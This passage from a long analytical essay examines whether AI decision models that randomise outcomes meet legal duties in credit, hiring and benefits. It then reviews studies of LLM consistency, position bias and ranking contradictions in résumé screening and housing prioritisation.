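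This gives some support to random variation among many employers, but none to the health official's draw. If hers is the only service that will pay for the operation, the systemic exclusion rate is her refusal rate. Drawing from the 55-45 split leaves about 45 of every 100 men without the operation and with nobody else to ask.

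## What the law demands of a decision

If the health official refuses a man by lot, he may have no other service to ask, but he may be able to challenge her decision in court. His chances depend on what duty she owed him. The law can require a decision-maker to give reasons, avoid discrimination, treat comparable people equally, or let people understand and contest an automated decision. Hardly any of these duties explicitly require the same file to get the same answer twice. But an undisclosed draw breaches most of them, because nobody can truthfully explain the result without mentioning the draw.

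### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have an unusually precise duty to give reasons. Suppose a bank's model varies its loan decisions to match the split in public opinion about who should get a loan. People divide 55 to 45 in favour of lending on applications like one woman's, but the model randomly selects "refuse" and the bank turns her down.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a bank 30 days after receiving a completed credit application to tell the applicant its decision. If the bank turns her down, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires it either to state its principal reasons specifically or to tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It isn't enough to write that she failed to meet the bank's internal standards or to reach a qualifying score.

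The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The bank need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the age of her car lowered her score, the bank must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore doesn't require the reasons to be good as long as they are true, which might seem to help a bank that draws lots.

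The bank could list the facts that lowered the woman's odds of getting a loan, such as a short time at her address. But those facts do little to explain the refusal, because a man with an identical file was approved. The outcomes differed because of a random number, and the commentary prohibits a lender from leaving out a factor that was a principal reason for its decision.

The bank could instead write "the draw went against you". That is true and specific, and its lawyers might argue that the random number was a factor it actually considered. This reading seems strained. When a person makes the decision, the commentary requires factors from the applicant's record. For a scoring system, it accepts methods that compare her score on each factor with other applicants' scores. A random number isn't in her record and describes nothing about her. The regulation also rejects statements of the bank's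 own policy as reasons, and saying that it drew lots is such a statement. The text doesn't mention random selection, though, so a court could disagree.

A partial lottery comes closer to complying. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores above 700, refuses everyone below 650 and draws lots for those in between. The commentary covers a similar arrangement, in which applicants in a "gray band" go to a human reviewer, and it requires the lender to give reasons from both stages. A woman who scored 670 could learn which factors kept her below 700 and work on them until she qualified without the lottery. But the only reason the bank could give her from the second stage would be the number she drew.

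These provisions require the bank to explain a refusal accurately, but they do not give the applicant a right to the same answer each time. The bank can refuse an application on Monday and approve the same one on Thursday without breaching them.

The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance about this duty without changing the duty. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2022 circular on refusals that depend on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and another from 2023 on the sample forms that lenders use (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the principle, a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The withdrawal notice did not question the content of any of the documents, according to *Federal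 Agency Interpretation* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The regulation's text would give no defence to a bank that didn't know its model was drawing answers at random, although the bank may now face less pressure from the regulator.

### Fair random numbers and unfair odds

Discrimination law usually distinguishes two wrongs. In American law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. European and British law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

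A random draw can have a disparate impact without any discriminatory intent. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people from each of two ethnic groups apply for interviews. Human recruiters would interview 55 percent of the first group and 43 percent of the second, and an employer uses a model that selects at the same rates. The model uses the same random number generator for everyone, and nobody at the company wants to exclude anyone. It still selects about 550 people from the first group and 430 from the second, because it gives applicants in the first group better odds.

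The second group's selection rate is 78 percent of the first group's. American agencies have long used a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact. (A model that always gave the recruiters' majority answer would do far worse, since it would interview everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Repeatability is no protection against discrimination.)

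Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs employment, and since 1991 its text has expressly covered disparate impact. Once applicants show that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The employer in the example could say only that recruiters tend to choose this way, which is not evidence about who can do the work. Applicants can also win by identifying an equally useful practice with less disparate impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it. An equal-chance lottery among the 2,000 qualified applicants would be an obvious candidate, so it may be easier to defend under Title VII than spread-matching.

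Whether the employer has also committed disparate treatment depends on how the gap arises. If the model gives different odds because it reads an applicant's race, the employer's lack of hostility is a weak defence, since American courts treat a policy that openly sorts people by a protected trait as intentional discrimination. If the gap arises from postcodes or breaks in employment, applicants would normally have to rely on disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but it did not repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue.

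Randomness makes both wrongs harder to prove. An applicant who finds that an identical candidate from the other group got an interview has learned little, because identical candidates often get different results even when the odds are equal. An auditor who saw only the decisions would again need several hundred applicants to detect the gap. An honest employer can also have trouble defending itself. An equal draw is a non-discriminatory reason for preferring one candidate, even if a foolish one, but an employer that kept no record of the draw may be unable to show that it was equal.

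### The change to credit discrimination rules in 2026

Lenders now face a different federal rule from employers. Regulation B recognised disparate impact for decades as the "effects test", until a final rule of April 2026 removed it. The CFPB presented its amendments as a clarification of what the statute requires. *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, on the legal news site Mondaq, quotes the new commentary, under which neutral criteria count as discrimination only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people with protected characteristics. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders, but it kept the duty to give reasons.

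Suppose the bank's spread-matching model approves 55 percent of married applicants and 43 percent of otherwise identical single ones. If the gap arises because the model uses marital status, the bank still faces liability under ECOA, which protects that characteristic. If the gap arises unintentionally from neutral facts, the amended regulation no longer provides a remedy.

The CFPB's revised ECOA rule may not last. The groups that sued in Washington in May 2026 argue that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that the Supreme Court read the same words in Title VII to cover effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. The parties' written arguments run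 until January 12, 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit in that state on October 29. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, one of the two organisations representing the plaintiffs.

States can also make their own rules on disparate impact, as New Jersey has. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lending industry's claim that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. For now, the same undisclosed draw could be open to challenge under one regulator's disparate-impact rules but not under another's.

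### Explaining and contesting automated decisions in Europe

European Union law imposes further duties when a decision is automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone, and since the SCHUFA ruling it can cover a credit score that lenders treat as decisive. If a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person has the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

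In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what information is meaningful. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the credit agency believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which would weigh the interests on each side.

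An undisclosed draw fails this test because the draw is part of the procedure that was actually applied. A disclosed draw could pass, but only if the company keeps good records. As with the appeal over a wrong age, a company that kept the customer's random number can tell her whether a correct income figure would have changed the result. If it discarded the number, it can tell her only that her chance would have been better. The law doesn't entitle her to the same answer twice, but the most useful kind of explanation requires a record that would let somebody reproduce the first answer.

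The right to contest a decision is harder to combine with a draw. Suppose 100 men with identical files apply, 45 are refused by a draw, and all 45 contest the result. A reviewer who reads the files and treats like cases alike will approve all 45 or none. If she approves them, the draw has only delayed their approval, and any man who had not contested would have lost out for being less persistent. If she draws again, she hasn't considered what they told her. It makes sense for her to check the odds and the number and then let the result stand only when there are too few places for everyone.

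The reason for letting people put their case applies to random draws as much as to fixed rules. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated assessment for state-provided carers that asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee. A model that matched the spread of human decisions on the completed form would have based this applicant's odds on a misleading entry.

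### Accuracy under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring consistency from the model itself. It classifies many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public services as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to remain consistently so throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

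This does not clearly require repeatability. A model that draws its answers with fixed odds can have the same error rate every month, and its variation is deliberate rather than a fault. The duty of accuracy is probably the bigger obstacle. The Act ties accuracy to a system's intended purpose, so matching public opinion does not by itself make a model accurate. If the purpose is to predict who will repay a loan, and the majority answer among human judges is usually right, drawing from their answers makes the system less accurate than it could easily be.

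The Act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An institution that hid the draw could not give that explanation. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

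### Arbitrary action by American agencies

Public bodies have to justify their decisions whether or not they use software. The Administrative Procedure Act requires American courts to set aside federal agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes. When an agency finds the same facts about two people but reaches opposite decisions, those facts can't explain the difference.

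In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the Supreme Court compared an immigration policy to a coin toss. The policy determined which long-term residents could ask for relief from deportation by checking whether the statutory ground for deporting them closely matched a ground in a different part of the law. That match had little to do with whether a person deserved to stay. Writing for a unanimous Court, Justice Elena Kagan said the Court would immediately strike down a policy of deciding by coin toss, because agencies must rely on relevant factors. The government also argued that its approach saved money, but Kagan answered that saving money can't justify an arbitrary policy, since otherwise coin flips would be a valid way to decide.

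An agency can still treat similar cases differently over time. It can change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it. But it must explain the difference, and a random number isn't an explanation unless the agency can also explain why it used chance.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* links the stricter standard for governments to their monopoly over some very consequential decisions. When a government agency refuses someone, that person often can't take the case elsewhere. The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, but state and local bodies have duties under the Constitution and their own laws.

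### Whether consistency is a separate ground of review in Britain

British courts have considered whether a public body acts unlawfully simply by treating like cases differently. The leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), arose from an investigation into tobacco pricing. Six companies admitted breaking competition law in return for lower penalties. One of them, TM Retail, asked what would happen if other companies appealed successfully, and the Office of Fair Trading assured TM Retail that it would benefit too. Six companies appealed and won. The Office repaid TM Retail but refused to repay Gallaher and another company, both of which had made the same kind of deal without asking for an assurance.

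The Court of Appeal held that the Office had breached a duty of equal treatment, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Carnwath held that domestic administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment, and that consistency is generally desirable but not an absolute rule. Courts generally consider inconsistency as an aspect of rationality, according to the barrister Goudie's (2018) summary of the judgment in *Administrative Law Principles*. The Supreme Court considered it rational to repay only TM Retail, because that company had relied on the assurance and could probably have brought a late appeal. Lord Briggs added that when a public body can avoid repeating a mistake only by treating people unequally, the body may choose which to do, provided its choice is lawful and rational.

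The legal scholar Mark Elliott thinks consistency should be a separate ground of review. He argues that courts apply the rationality test too loosely, that a separate ground would let them develop clearer rules, and that equality before the law is important enough to deserve one. The opposing argument is that courts already decide whether two cases are alike whenever they apply precedent. Once they find an inconsistency, they must still ask whether it was justified, which the existing grounds cover. A separate ground could also make rationality vaguer, because unequal treatment is one of the clearest signs of an irrational decision.

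The dispute mainly affects what the tumour patient has to prove. If unequal treatment were a separate ground of review, he could show that another man with an identical file was treated differently, and the service would have to justify the difference. Under the present law, he must show that the decision was irrational or broke another established rule. Lord Carnwath thought the choice of test made no difference in *Gallaher*, and it might make none here. The classic British example of an irrational decision is dismissing a teacher for having red hair, and the random number is just as irrelevant to a patient's need for surgery.

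Drawing once for each type of file and applying the stored result to every file of that type would remove the inconsistency but raise another legal problem. A British public body with discretion may follow a policy, but it must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official who refused every such patient because of one old draw, and would not consider exceptions, would break that rule.

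### Lotteries that the law authorizes

*Judulang* was an immigration case, and American immigration law also contains a lottery. Congress set aside up to 55,000 visas a year for people from countries that have sent few immigrants to the United States. Applicants must have finished secondary school or have two years' experience in skilled work, and the statute requires the government to issue visas to those who qualify strictly in random order.

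In 2011 the State Department found that its software had picked about 90 percent of the diversity visa lottery's winners from the first two days of a 30-day entry period. It cancelled the results for about 22,000 people and held a new draw. Some of them sued, and in *Smirnov v. Clinton* a federal court sided with the Department because the first selection had not been random. Enforcing the statute's requirement of random selection protects equal chances, and the winners of the defective draw had no right to the same result in the new one.

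Federal law also uses chance to allocate the burden of jury service, requiring courts to choose jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community under a written plan. England's School Admissions Code lets oversubscribed schools allocate places at random if they explain the process clearly, give priority to children in state care, and have someone independent supervise the draw. When a place later becomes free, the school must hold a new draw among the children on the waiting list.

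A court can also suggest a lottery when no statute provides for one. In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), the authority received about 90,000 applications a year for roughly 10,000 homes, and families complained that it chose tenants without any fair order. The federal appeals court held that the authority needed standards that applicants could find out. If many families were equally qualified under those standards, the authority could choose among them by lot or by date of application.

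These lotteries are lawful partly because the authorities publish the rules before anyone enters, and all applicants must meet the same conditions. The rules also determine the odds. Authorities rarely know the percentage in advance, because it depends on how many people apply, but anyone can calculate it afterwards from the number of entries and places. The odds need not be equal for everyone. The visa law gives different regions different shares under a formula that Congress enacted.

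If the health official published a 55 percent chance of surgery, her draw would have one of these features. She would still need legal authority to ration by chance and a reason for doing so. There are too few visas, school places and public homes for everyone who applies, so some people must go without, whatever method the authority uses. The deportation relief in *Judulang* was not rationed in this way, and neither were the two operations, since the health service could afford both. None of these lotteries bases a person's odds on how many members of the public would choose that person.

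### Where the law requires the same answer twice

The law requires the same decision every time when a rule leaves the official no choice. Suppose a statute entitles every unemployed person who meets three conditions to a benefit. If a claimant meets them, the only lawful decision is to grant it, no matter how often he applies or how many people would prefer to refuse him. Deciding at random would be unlawful even if the odds were published, because any chance below 100 percent would deny some people a benefit they are entitled to.

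| Duty | Undisclosed draw | Disclosed and recorded draw | Must the same file get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for refusing credit (US) | Fails | Probably fails, though a lottery near a cut-off comes closer | No |
| Avoiding discrimination | Fails if the odds depend on a protected trait, and may fail if they have a disparate impact | The same, but the odds are easier to check | No |
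| Explanation and human review (GDPR) | Fails | Can comply if the number is on record and a person can reconsider the file | No |
| Accuracy and robustness (AI Act) | Doubtful if draws add errors | Also doubtful if draws add errors | Unclear |
| Rational decisions by public bodies (US and UK) | Very likely fails | Can comply if there is authority and a good reason to use chance | No, but a difference needs a justification |
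| Paying a fixed legal entitlement | Fails | Fails | Yes |

Giving the same answer every time isn't enough to satisfy the duties to give reasons, either. If a bank's model refused a woman credit on every attempt and the bank couldn't tell her which facts had counted against her, the bank would break Regulation B even though the decision involved no randomness.

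## Hiring, credit and benefits compared

An employer, a bank and a benefits office can all ask a model whether to accept or refuse an applicant. The table compares their decisions by stakes, finality, rivalry and legal duty. Benefits have two rows because some programmes must help everyone who qualifies, while others have a fixed number of places.

| Decision | Stakes | Finality | Rivalry | Main legal duty |
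|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job vacancy | A wage, though most applicants have other chances | Final once someone takes the job | Yes | Avoid discrimination |
| A loan | Anything from a phone contract to a home | Applicants can usually try another lender | Mostly no | Avoid discrimination and, in the US, give true and specific reasons for a refusal |
| An entitlement, such as unemployment benefit | Rent and food | Appeals and back payments are possible, but a family may lose its home first | No | Pay everyone who qualifies |
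| A capped programme, such as housing places | A home | Final until another place comes free, and often nobody else offers one | Yes | Follow the programme's priorities |

The rows differ little in stakes, because a wrong refusal can do serious harm in all of them. They differ much more in rivalry, meaning whether accepting one applicant requires refusing another. When three equally excellent candidates apply for one vacancy, the employer has to refuse two of them and needs a fair way to choose. A lender with enough money for every qualified borrower never faces that choice, because refusing one borrower doesn't help another.

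Whether there is enough money or enough places for every qualified applicant matters more than whether the decision concerns hiring, credit or benefits. A charity with £20,000 for interest-free loans and £100,000 of good applications is running a capped programme, so it can't fund them all. A warehouse that needs 500 workers and has 300 qualified applicants can hire every one of them.

### Hiring: finding the better candidate

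An employer has no reason to draw lots between two candidates if one is plainly better, so it matters whether models can tell when one is. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with résumés whose correct order they knew. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications in real job descriptions. They made better versions by adding up to three preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing up to three required ones. For equal pairs, they reworded a résumé and added details that signalled race or gender. Nine models, including the two that wrote the résumés, compared the pairs and could choose either candidate or neither.

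| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Tied equal candidates (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

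(The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.)

Llama 3.3 70B tied nearly all the equal candidates, but it also tied about half the pairs in which one candidate had an extra qualification, so a high tie rate alone does not show that a model compares candidates well. In the median model, declining to choose accounted for 93 percent of errors on unequal pairs.

An employer who settled every tie with a fair draw would therefore award some jobs by chance that should have gone to the better candidate. If the mix of errors is the same for pairs one qualification apart as for all pairs, the better candidate would get the job about 93 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 72 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. The loss is modest for GPT-5, and newer models may well do better.

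Real hiring is harder than this test. The models chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often, on average, when the researchers used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. The test also covers only pairs in which one candidate has all the other's qualifications and more. Recruiters are more likely to disagree when one candidate has more experience and the other has better training, and the study has no correct answer for such pairs.

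### Ties, forced choices and the order of the list

Two audits from September 2026 show that models' choices depend heavily on whether they may call a tie. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They varied only a closing section on community activities and interests, which signalled an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none. Nine open models then compared résumés with this section to résumés without it.

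When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 percent of the résumé pairs as ties. When it forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer résumés with the extra section, and chose the culturally neutral version most often. In forced choices against an Anglo comparator, one group's selection rate was 39 percent of the other's, far below the 80 percent that American agencies use as a rule of thumb. This gap disappeared when the models could choose a tie.

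Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because they attribute it to the question's format, not to prejudice. Their argument isn't quite complete. Showing each pair in both orders should cancel out a preference for the first résumé, so order alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A model that rates two résumés as tied may also still favor one when it has to choose. But when the models scored résumés one at a time, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100, which supports Chen and Xiao's explanation.

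A spurious ratio can still harm applicants. An employer who forbids the model to declare ties and acts on its answers could reject many more people from one group than from another.

The other audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), covers lending and medical triage as well as hiring. They took 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases, put 40 names on each, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked files in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

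Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking task always allowed ties. They reason that if two applications are identical, the only systematic thing a forced order can reflect is their position in the list. Even with ties allowed, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 of a place. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

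The models tied the four applications every time when they differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They may behave differently with ordinary applicants, for two reasons. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The texts were also identical apart from one detail, whereas real applicants word their applications differently. When Castleman and colleagues reworded their equal résumés to reflect this, some of the models they tested rarely tied them.

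Position does not always favour the same candidate. Roy and colleagues gave four open models pairs of résumés in which one was stronger, and all four picked the stronger candidate more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best in last place. An employer therefore can't correct for position with a fixed rule such as moving everyone up by a tenth of a place. It can ask the model about each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, or have the model assess each candidate alone.

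Assessing candidates one at a time avoids the order problem, but yes-or-no decisions can miss differences in qualifications. In Roy and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it shortlisted every version of the résumé every time. Its shortlisting decisions were perfectly repeatable but useless for telling the candidates apart. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did, but the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that switched models and kept its old cut-off could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

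The features of a vacancy are reasons to choose the better candidate on job-related evidence and to allow ties. If tied candidates outnumber the available interviews or jobs, the employer should hold one recorded draw among them at equal odds. A weighted lottery, which would give weaker candidates a smaller chance, is harder to justify because it is doubtful that applicants have a claim, in Broome's sense, to a particular job. Disagreement among recruiters shouldn't set the odds either, since the employer can ask them what they disagree about.

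### Credit: approving everyone who qualifies

A lender decides whether each applicant is likely enough to repay, and can approve them all. A loan is also easier to divide than a job, so a lender who is unsure can offer £3,000 instead of £5,000. The lender can also ask for a guarantor or check another payslip. Broome's case for lotteries concerns indivisible goods that not everyone can have, so it seldom applies to credit.

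The lending part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit found no significant differences between demographic groups. The models approved 56 percent of applications. The ratings data were sufficient to rule out an advantage for Black applicants as large as the 0.09 points reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. However, the rankings data could not rule out a penalty for Asian applicants as large as the one in that study. This uncertainty matters less in lending because lenders normally don't need to rank their customers.

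Group averages can't show whether a model treats individuals consistently. A model that approved a random 56 percent of files could produce the same averages as one that always approved the same 56 percent. Vohra and Ravikiran used the setting meant to make models give their most likely answer, but they note that it doesn't guarantee identical outputs and that two of the five services added randomness. Their error margins for the group comparisons leave out variation between runs, so a lender can't use them to estimate how often an applicant's result would change if the model assessed the same file again.

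Roy and colleagues' hiring data show how this can look for an individual. They found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with protected castes. Yet GPT-OSS-120B, which had given both versions of one résumé 85, scored them 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy" after the researchers removed two qualifications. (They picked out such examples after seeing the results, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction.)

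A lender can measure repeatability by submitting old applications twice. If it resubmits 300 randomly chosen files and no decision changes, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its decisions would change if resubmitted. At a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, that could still be up to 1,000 decisions.

Run-to-run variation in a model's scores would mostly affect decisions about people near the cut-off. Suppose a model's score for a file varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, and the lender approves scores of 70 or more. A woman whose average score is 76 is almost certain to be approved on every run. A woman whose average is 71 is approved 69 percent of the time, so two submissions of her file would produce different decisions 43 percent of the time. Averaging 25 scores for each file would cut that figure to about 1 percent. Storing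 the first decision would stop her result from changing, but another borrower with an identical file could still get a different decision.

Lenders have one good reason to approve some applicants at random. A bank can only find out whether people repay by lending to them, so if it never approves anyone scoring below 70, it can't tell whether its cut-off is too high. It could approve a small random sample of those people and see how many repay. This adds approvals without taking a loan away from anyone, and the refused applicants can still learn which facts kept them below the cut-off. The odds of approval should depend on what the bank needs to learn and how much it can afford to lose, not on public opinion about who deserves a loan.

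Apart from such samples, a lender should approve everyone who meets its criteria and give the same file the same answer. Doing so also makes it much easier to give the true and specific reasons that American law requires when a lender refuses credit.

### Benefits that everyone eligible must receive

Random selection is even harder to justify for benefits that people are legally entitled to, since any chance of refusal would deny some of them money they are owed. Refusing them also doesn't free a place for anyone else.

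Officials may still be uncertain about the facts. Suppose that, on the evidence, each claimant in a group has an 80 percent chance of being eligible. If the office approves 80 percent of them at random, it will wrongly refuse 16 percent of the group and wrongly pay another 16 percent. If it pays them all, it will wrongly pay 20 percent and refuse nobody who qualifies. The random method makes more mistakes, and half of them are refusals that may leave people unable to pay their rent. Asking for a missing document would often be better than either method.

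If officials disagree about what the rule means, as the Polish experts did about "basic life needs", the office should apply one interpretation until a ministry or court settles the question. It should tell refused claimants which interpretation it used, so that they can challenge it.

The rule for an entitlement is to pay every claimant who meets the conditions and to investigate doubtful cases. If an office uses a model, the model's answers should be repeatable, and an official who can reconsider the file should check any refusal.

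### Ranking households for a limited number of homes

Most places cap housing programmes for homeless people, so someone has to decide which households to house first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues tested whether models could do this for 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. American homelessness services must consider vulnerability, and the city had scored these households with official questionnaires. The researchers gave the answers to two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, which they could run on their own computers to keep the data confidential.

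The models compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so they used a random 40 percent of pairs. They ran the procedure twice and measured agreement between the runs with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For Llama, ρ was 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. For DeepSeek, it was 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03, respectively.

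These differences are large enough to change who gets a home. In the records, 116 of the 698 families received intensive housing help. If 116 places had gone to the families at the top of Llama's ranking, about 90 of the places would have gone to different families in the second run than in the first, assuming the scores behind the rankings are roughly normally distributed.

The rankings also correlated only weakly with official priorities. Llama's correlations with the main vulnerability score ranged from −0.07 to −0.20, so it tended slightly to rank households with higher official scores lower. DeepSeek's ranged from 0.04 to 0.22. The official scores have well-known faults, including possible racial bias, so disagreeing with them doesn't prove the models wrong, but two runs of the same model can't both be right if they disagree this much.

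Larger models looked more consistent on a simpler task. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, the ten pairs of households from the earlier housing experiment, ten times each. A model usually favoured the same household in a given pair every time. Without risk predictions, however, it would favour the more vulnerable household in one pair and the one likely to do better in another, so a housing service could not say what policy the model's answers followed.

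### Circular preferences and agreement between runs

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, separates contradictions within one run from changes between runs. The researchers used the same St. Louis households, along with 500 emergency-room patients. They looked for circular triads, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so no ranking can satisfy all three judgments.

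Circular triads are easy to count when a model has compared every pair. In a group of three that is not circular, exactly one household beats both of the others. A household with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 groups. For n households, the number of circular triads is therefore

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum over all households of s(s − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940, compares T with the largest number possible:

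ζ = 1 − T/T_max.

A coefficient of 1 means no contradictions, and 0 means as many as possible. Suppose five households win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. There are ten groups of three. In 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of them, one household beats both others, which leaves two circular triads. Five households can produce at most five circular triads, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A model that chose at random between every pair in a long list would make about a quarter of the groups circular and score close to 0.

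For agreement between runs, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Either measure can be high when the other is low. A program that put the households in a new random order on each run, and answered every comparison from that order, would have a ζ of 1, but its rankings from two runs would be unrelated. Another program could give the same circular answers on every run and always produce the same final ranking.

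| Cases and model | Coefficient of consistency (ζ) | Agreement between runs (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Families: Llama-3-8B | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| Families: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.815 | 0.885 |
| Families: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 0.930 |
| Young people: Llama-3-8B | 0.917 | 0.923 |
| Young people: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.851 | 0.887 |
| Young people: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients: Llama-3-8B | 0.900 | 0.895 |
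| Emergency patients: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Emergency patients: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama's choices contradicted one another least in every group, including single adults, for whom its coefficient was 0.929. Pokharel and colleagues emphasise that Qwen's choices always agreed best between runs, so a service could pick a different model depending on which of the two measures it checked. That is true for families, but for emergency patients the three models' agreement between runs differs by less than 0.003, which is too little to choose by.

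A coefficient that looks high can still allow many contradictions. Qwen's coefficient of 0.793 for families means that about 5 percent of groups of three were circular. At that rate, there would be almost three million circular groups if the model compared every pair of the 698 families.

Runs agreed much more closely than in the earlier study, even for Llama-3-8B, which both studies used. The change of measure doesn't explain this, because τ is normally lower than ρ for the same two rankings. The later study defined vulnerability in the prompt, allowed ties, asked for a short justification and had another model resolve contradictory answers. The researchers had also revised the prompts to improve consistency. It isn't clear which change mattered most, but the same model can evidently be erratic or fairly stable depending on how a service sets it up. On the same assumption as before, a second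 run would give about 13 of the 116 places to different families, instead of about 90.

The study also reports that the share of circular triads stays nearly constant as the list gets longer. The researchers infer that the models' contradictions aren't confined to close cases, because a standard statistical model that confines them to close cases would predict a falling share. But the researchers drew their shorter lists at random from the full one, and a random selection has the same expected share of circular triads as the full list, whatever causes them. The result still means that a service can estimate ζ by comparing every pair among 30 households, which takes only 435 questions.

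### Why instability is not human disagreement

A model's choices can vary without matching the disagreement among caseworkers or recruiters, so a vendor can't defend an inconsistent model just by pointing out that people disagree too. Suppose a model always picks the first of two résumés, and the employer shuffles the order. The model will choose each candidate half the time, even if 95 percent of recruiters prefer one of them, which puts it at a distance of 0.45 from the human split.

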